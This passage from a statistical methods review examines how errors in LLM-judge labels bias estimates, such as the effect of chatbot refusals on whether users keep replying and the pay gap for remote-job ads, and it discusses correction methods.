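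Chance accounts for less of the variation in refusals than the design might suggest. In each of the nine WildChat combinations (of 13 in total), a ranking based only on prompt features placed a refused conversation above an answered one at least 88% of the time, so the estimates depend heavily on the adjustment. Estimates from pairs of prompts that match almost word for word depend on it least. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the loss estimated from these pairs was 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, it was 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with a main estimate of 9.8.

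The estimates measure abandoned conversations, and the number of users who leave the service could be much smaller. Someone who gets a refusal may paste the prompt into a new conversation and carry on there, which the study counts as leaving. In the three largest WildChat combinations, about 80% of the matched pairs came from the same user.

### Errors in the refusal label

The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, with WildGuard as a substitute where OpenAI's content filter blocked the request. Kireyev assumes that label errors unrelated to the outcome can only shrink the effect, not reverse its sign. This is true if refusals push all users in the same direction, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a refusal lowers the reply rate by 10 points for half the refused prompts and raises it by 6 points for the rest, an average change of −2 points. If label errors shrink the first effect to 40% of its size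 and the second to 90%, the measured average is +0.7 points.

Kireyev did not compare the labels with human ones. The evidence for their accuracy is that the two judges agreed on 89% of first responses. But refusals are uncommon, so the judges could often agree by chance. Two judges that each labelled a random 10% of responses as refusals would agree 82% of the time.

Two further checks are more informative. One repeats the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone. The other calculates the smallest number of labels that, if wrong, could bring the estimate to zero. The table shows both for the seven significant effects, with the judges' observed rate of disagreement in brackets.

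| Model and traffic | Effect, main label (points) | Effect, WildGuard (points) | False refusals needed | Missed refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −13.8 | 51.3% (11.7%) | 20.8% (0.7%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −11.8 | 48.7% (6.4%) | 15.6% (2.0%) |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −13.0 | 40.2% (18.4%) | 14.4% (1.5%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −6.8 | 31.5% (4.5%) | 12.5% (1.9%) |
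| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −5.4 | 42.0% (20.3%) | 8.5% (5.7%) |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −1.8 | 24.0% (9.3%) | 9.1% (7.6%) |
| GPT-4o, risky traffic | −2.9 | −2.1 | 28.9% (12.5%) | 3.1% (2.4%) |

With WildGuard's labels, every effect except Vicuna-13b's stayed significant, although these intervals are too narrow because they don't account for repeated users. WildGuard is not an ideal second judge, since it missed more than a third of refusals in the audit by Chang and colleagues.

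The last row shows how the thresholds work. The published figures imply that 7.1% of users replied after a refusal, while 10.0% would have replied after an answer. Suppose some of the labelled refusals were really answers, and none of those users replied. Removing them raises the reply rate after true refusals, which reaches the same 10.0% if 28.9% of the labels were wrong. (This threshold is the relative loss, 2.9/10.0.) Now suppose instead that some labelled answers were really refusals, and all of those users replied. Only 3.1% of the labelled answers would then have to be wrong to remove the difference, barely more than the 2.4% on which the judges disagreed.

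These margins are somewhat generous. The two judges may share errors, and it takes fewer wrong labels to make an effect non-significant than to bring it to zero. The formula also treats the predicted reply rate after an answer as fixed. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the whole analysis, the threshold for false refusals fell from 28.9% to 24.5% for GPT-4o on risky traffic, and from 31.5% to 17.6% for the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo.

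Partial refusals are the most likely source of label error that is related to the outcome. A response that declines one request and offers something else is hard to label and may also keep the user talking.

### An audit that found errors related to the outcome

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) tested for this problem with human readers. The study used a small Qwen model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements were for remote jobs, then estimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs. About 95% of the jobs the model labelled remote were remote according to their text, so checking only those labels would have been reassuring. But the model missed 55% of the jobs employers had marked as remote.

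The remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught in the same group of similar advertisements. The model tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and long advertisements were for better-paid jobs. Its labels gave a pay gap of 0.086 on the log scale, compared with 0.150 from the employers' own field. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the gap was 0.128. About two thirds of the bias therefore came from which jobs the model missed.

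A correction based on error rates cannot remove that part. Let a be the share of jobs labelled remote that are not remote, and b the share of jobs not labelled remote that are. If errors are unrelated to pay, the measured gap is (1 − a − b) times the true gap. In the group where remote work was rarest, the true gap was 0.417 and the multiplier was 0.60, so the measured gap would have been 0.25 if errors were unrelated to pay. It was 0.141. Correcting it by dividing by 0.60 gives 0.23, little more than half the true gap.

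Farahat's correction works like prediction-powered inference, so it needs no assumption about the Qwen model's errors. A person and a language model each read 650 advertisements, including many that the Qwen model had not labelled remote. Farahat uses the differences between their labels and the Qwen model's to correct the averages within each group. The corrected gap is about 0.14, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.19. The interval just includes the uncorrected estimate, so the audit was too small to rule out that estimate without the employers' field.

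The readers did not see the salary. In an earlier round, when the human reader could see it, their remote labels tracked pay about three times as steeply. People who check refusal labels should likewise not know whether the user replied, and they need to read responses labelled as answers as well as those labelled as refusals.

The study also shows that one regression coefficient can hide two different effects. After correction, the pay gap was 0.12 to 0.13 for remote jobs and would be 0.20 to 0.21 for the others. An ordinary regression averages the two and gives more weight to the smaller group, so remote jobs got 81% of the weight although they made up 13% of the advertisements. If harmful replies are rare, a similar regression would mainly estimate the effect of harm for the kinds of prompt that already draw it. Kireyev avoids this ambiguity by estimating the effect for refused conversations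 only.

### What a graded refusal score would allow

Richardson and colleagues' estimators cannot correct a refusal label, because they assume normal errors that are independent of the truth. A corrected score based on Kireyev's formula could, because the formula is linear in V. A researcher who knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity for refusals could replace V with (V + Sp − 1)/J, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, and would need to correct π, m₀ and p in the same way. This extension, which is original to this report, fails if the judge's errors are related to the user's reply.

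A judge could instead grade each response on a scale from a full answer to a flat refusal. Partial refusals would score in the middle, and the researcher could estimate how the reply rate changes with the degree of refusal. The corrected g-formula would suit these data best, with a linear or log link because the outcome is yes-or-no. Weighting would probably be unstable because the prompt features predict refusals so well. Many responses would still be at the two ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction.

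Some studies collect graded scores and then reduce them to yes-or-no labels. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. A Gemini model scored from 0 to 10 how well each message matched descriptions such as "expresses romantic interest". The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match, or 9 or more for the most serious categories, and found that romantic messages tended to come before much longer conversations. The judge agreed with human labels (a kappa of 0.57) almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.61), but the researchers did not correct the association for label error. The full scores would not have been enough to estimate a dose-response curve, because the researchers treat them as a measure of the judge's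 confidence, and a message that the judge matches more confidently is not necessarily more intense.

### Corrections applied to numerical exposures

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, corrects for measurement error in a numerical exposure by dividing the estimated effect by a reliability. The exposure is the model quality that each user experiences, calculated as an average of human ratings of the model on coding, writing and other tasks, weighted by how much the user did of each in the first seven weeks. In simulated data with a true effect of 1.0 on the number of active days, the uncorrected estimate was 0.876. Dividing it by 0.861, the average correlation of users' task weights between periods, gave 1.017.

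This result says little about correcting a judge's scores, because the error is in the task weights and the method takes the quality ratings as exact. The same correction also made the estimates worse for the other two outcomes:

| Outcome | True effect | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.017 |
| Session duration | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.459 |
| Risk of leaving | −0.600 | −0.817 | −0.949 |

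Tribbia explains the result for session duration by Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the recorded one. An analyst would create this error by giving every output in a harm category the category's average severity. Berkson error does not attenuate the slope of a linear regression, so dividing by a reliability only inflates it. But all three outcomes share the same exposure, and the paper describes the exposure's error as classical when it discusses active days. The good result for session duration may be partly luck, since the uncorrected estimate ranged from 78% to 104% of the truth in simulated samples of 500 users.

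*What Makes a Good Response?*, the study of interview answers, uses simulation extrapolation and assumes independent, normally distributed errors in seven ratings. It bases the amount of added noise on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Alpha between the judge and the median of three human raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 across the ratings.

The researchers measured alpha on 100 excerpts chosen to include equal numbers of each rating. This sample probably varies more in quality than ordinary answers do, which tends to raise alpha, so the procedure may have added too little noise. The ratings also run only from 1 to 3, so their errors can't be normally distributed.

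The researchers' own error analysis casts doubt on whether the judge's errors are independent across scales. Of the 40 largest disagreements between the judge and the human raters, 10 involved very short answers, which the judge rated lower than people did on most qualities, and 19 involved specialist language. If the judge underrates a short answer on several scales, its errors on those scales are correlated. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) points out that simulation extrapolation was designed for a single exposure with classical error, and that with several exposures it is unclear how closely the added noise must match the correlations between their errors. The 100 excerpts with human ratings could provide a rough estimate of those correlations for the interview study.
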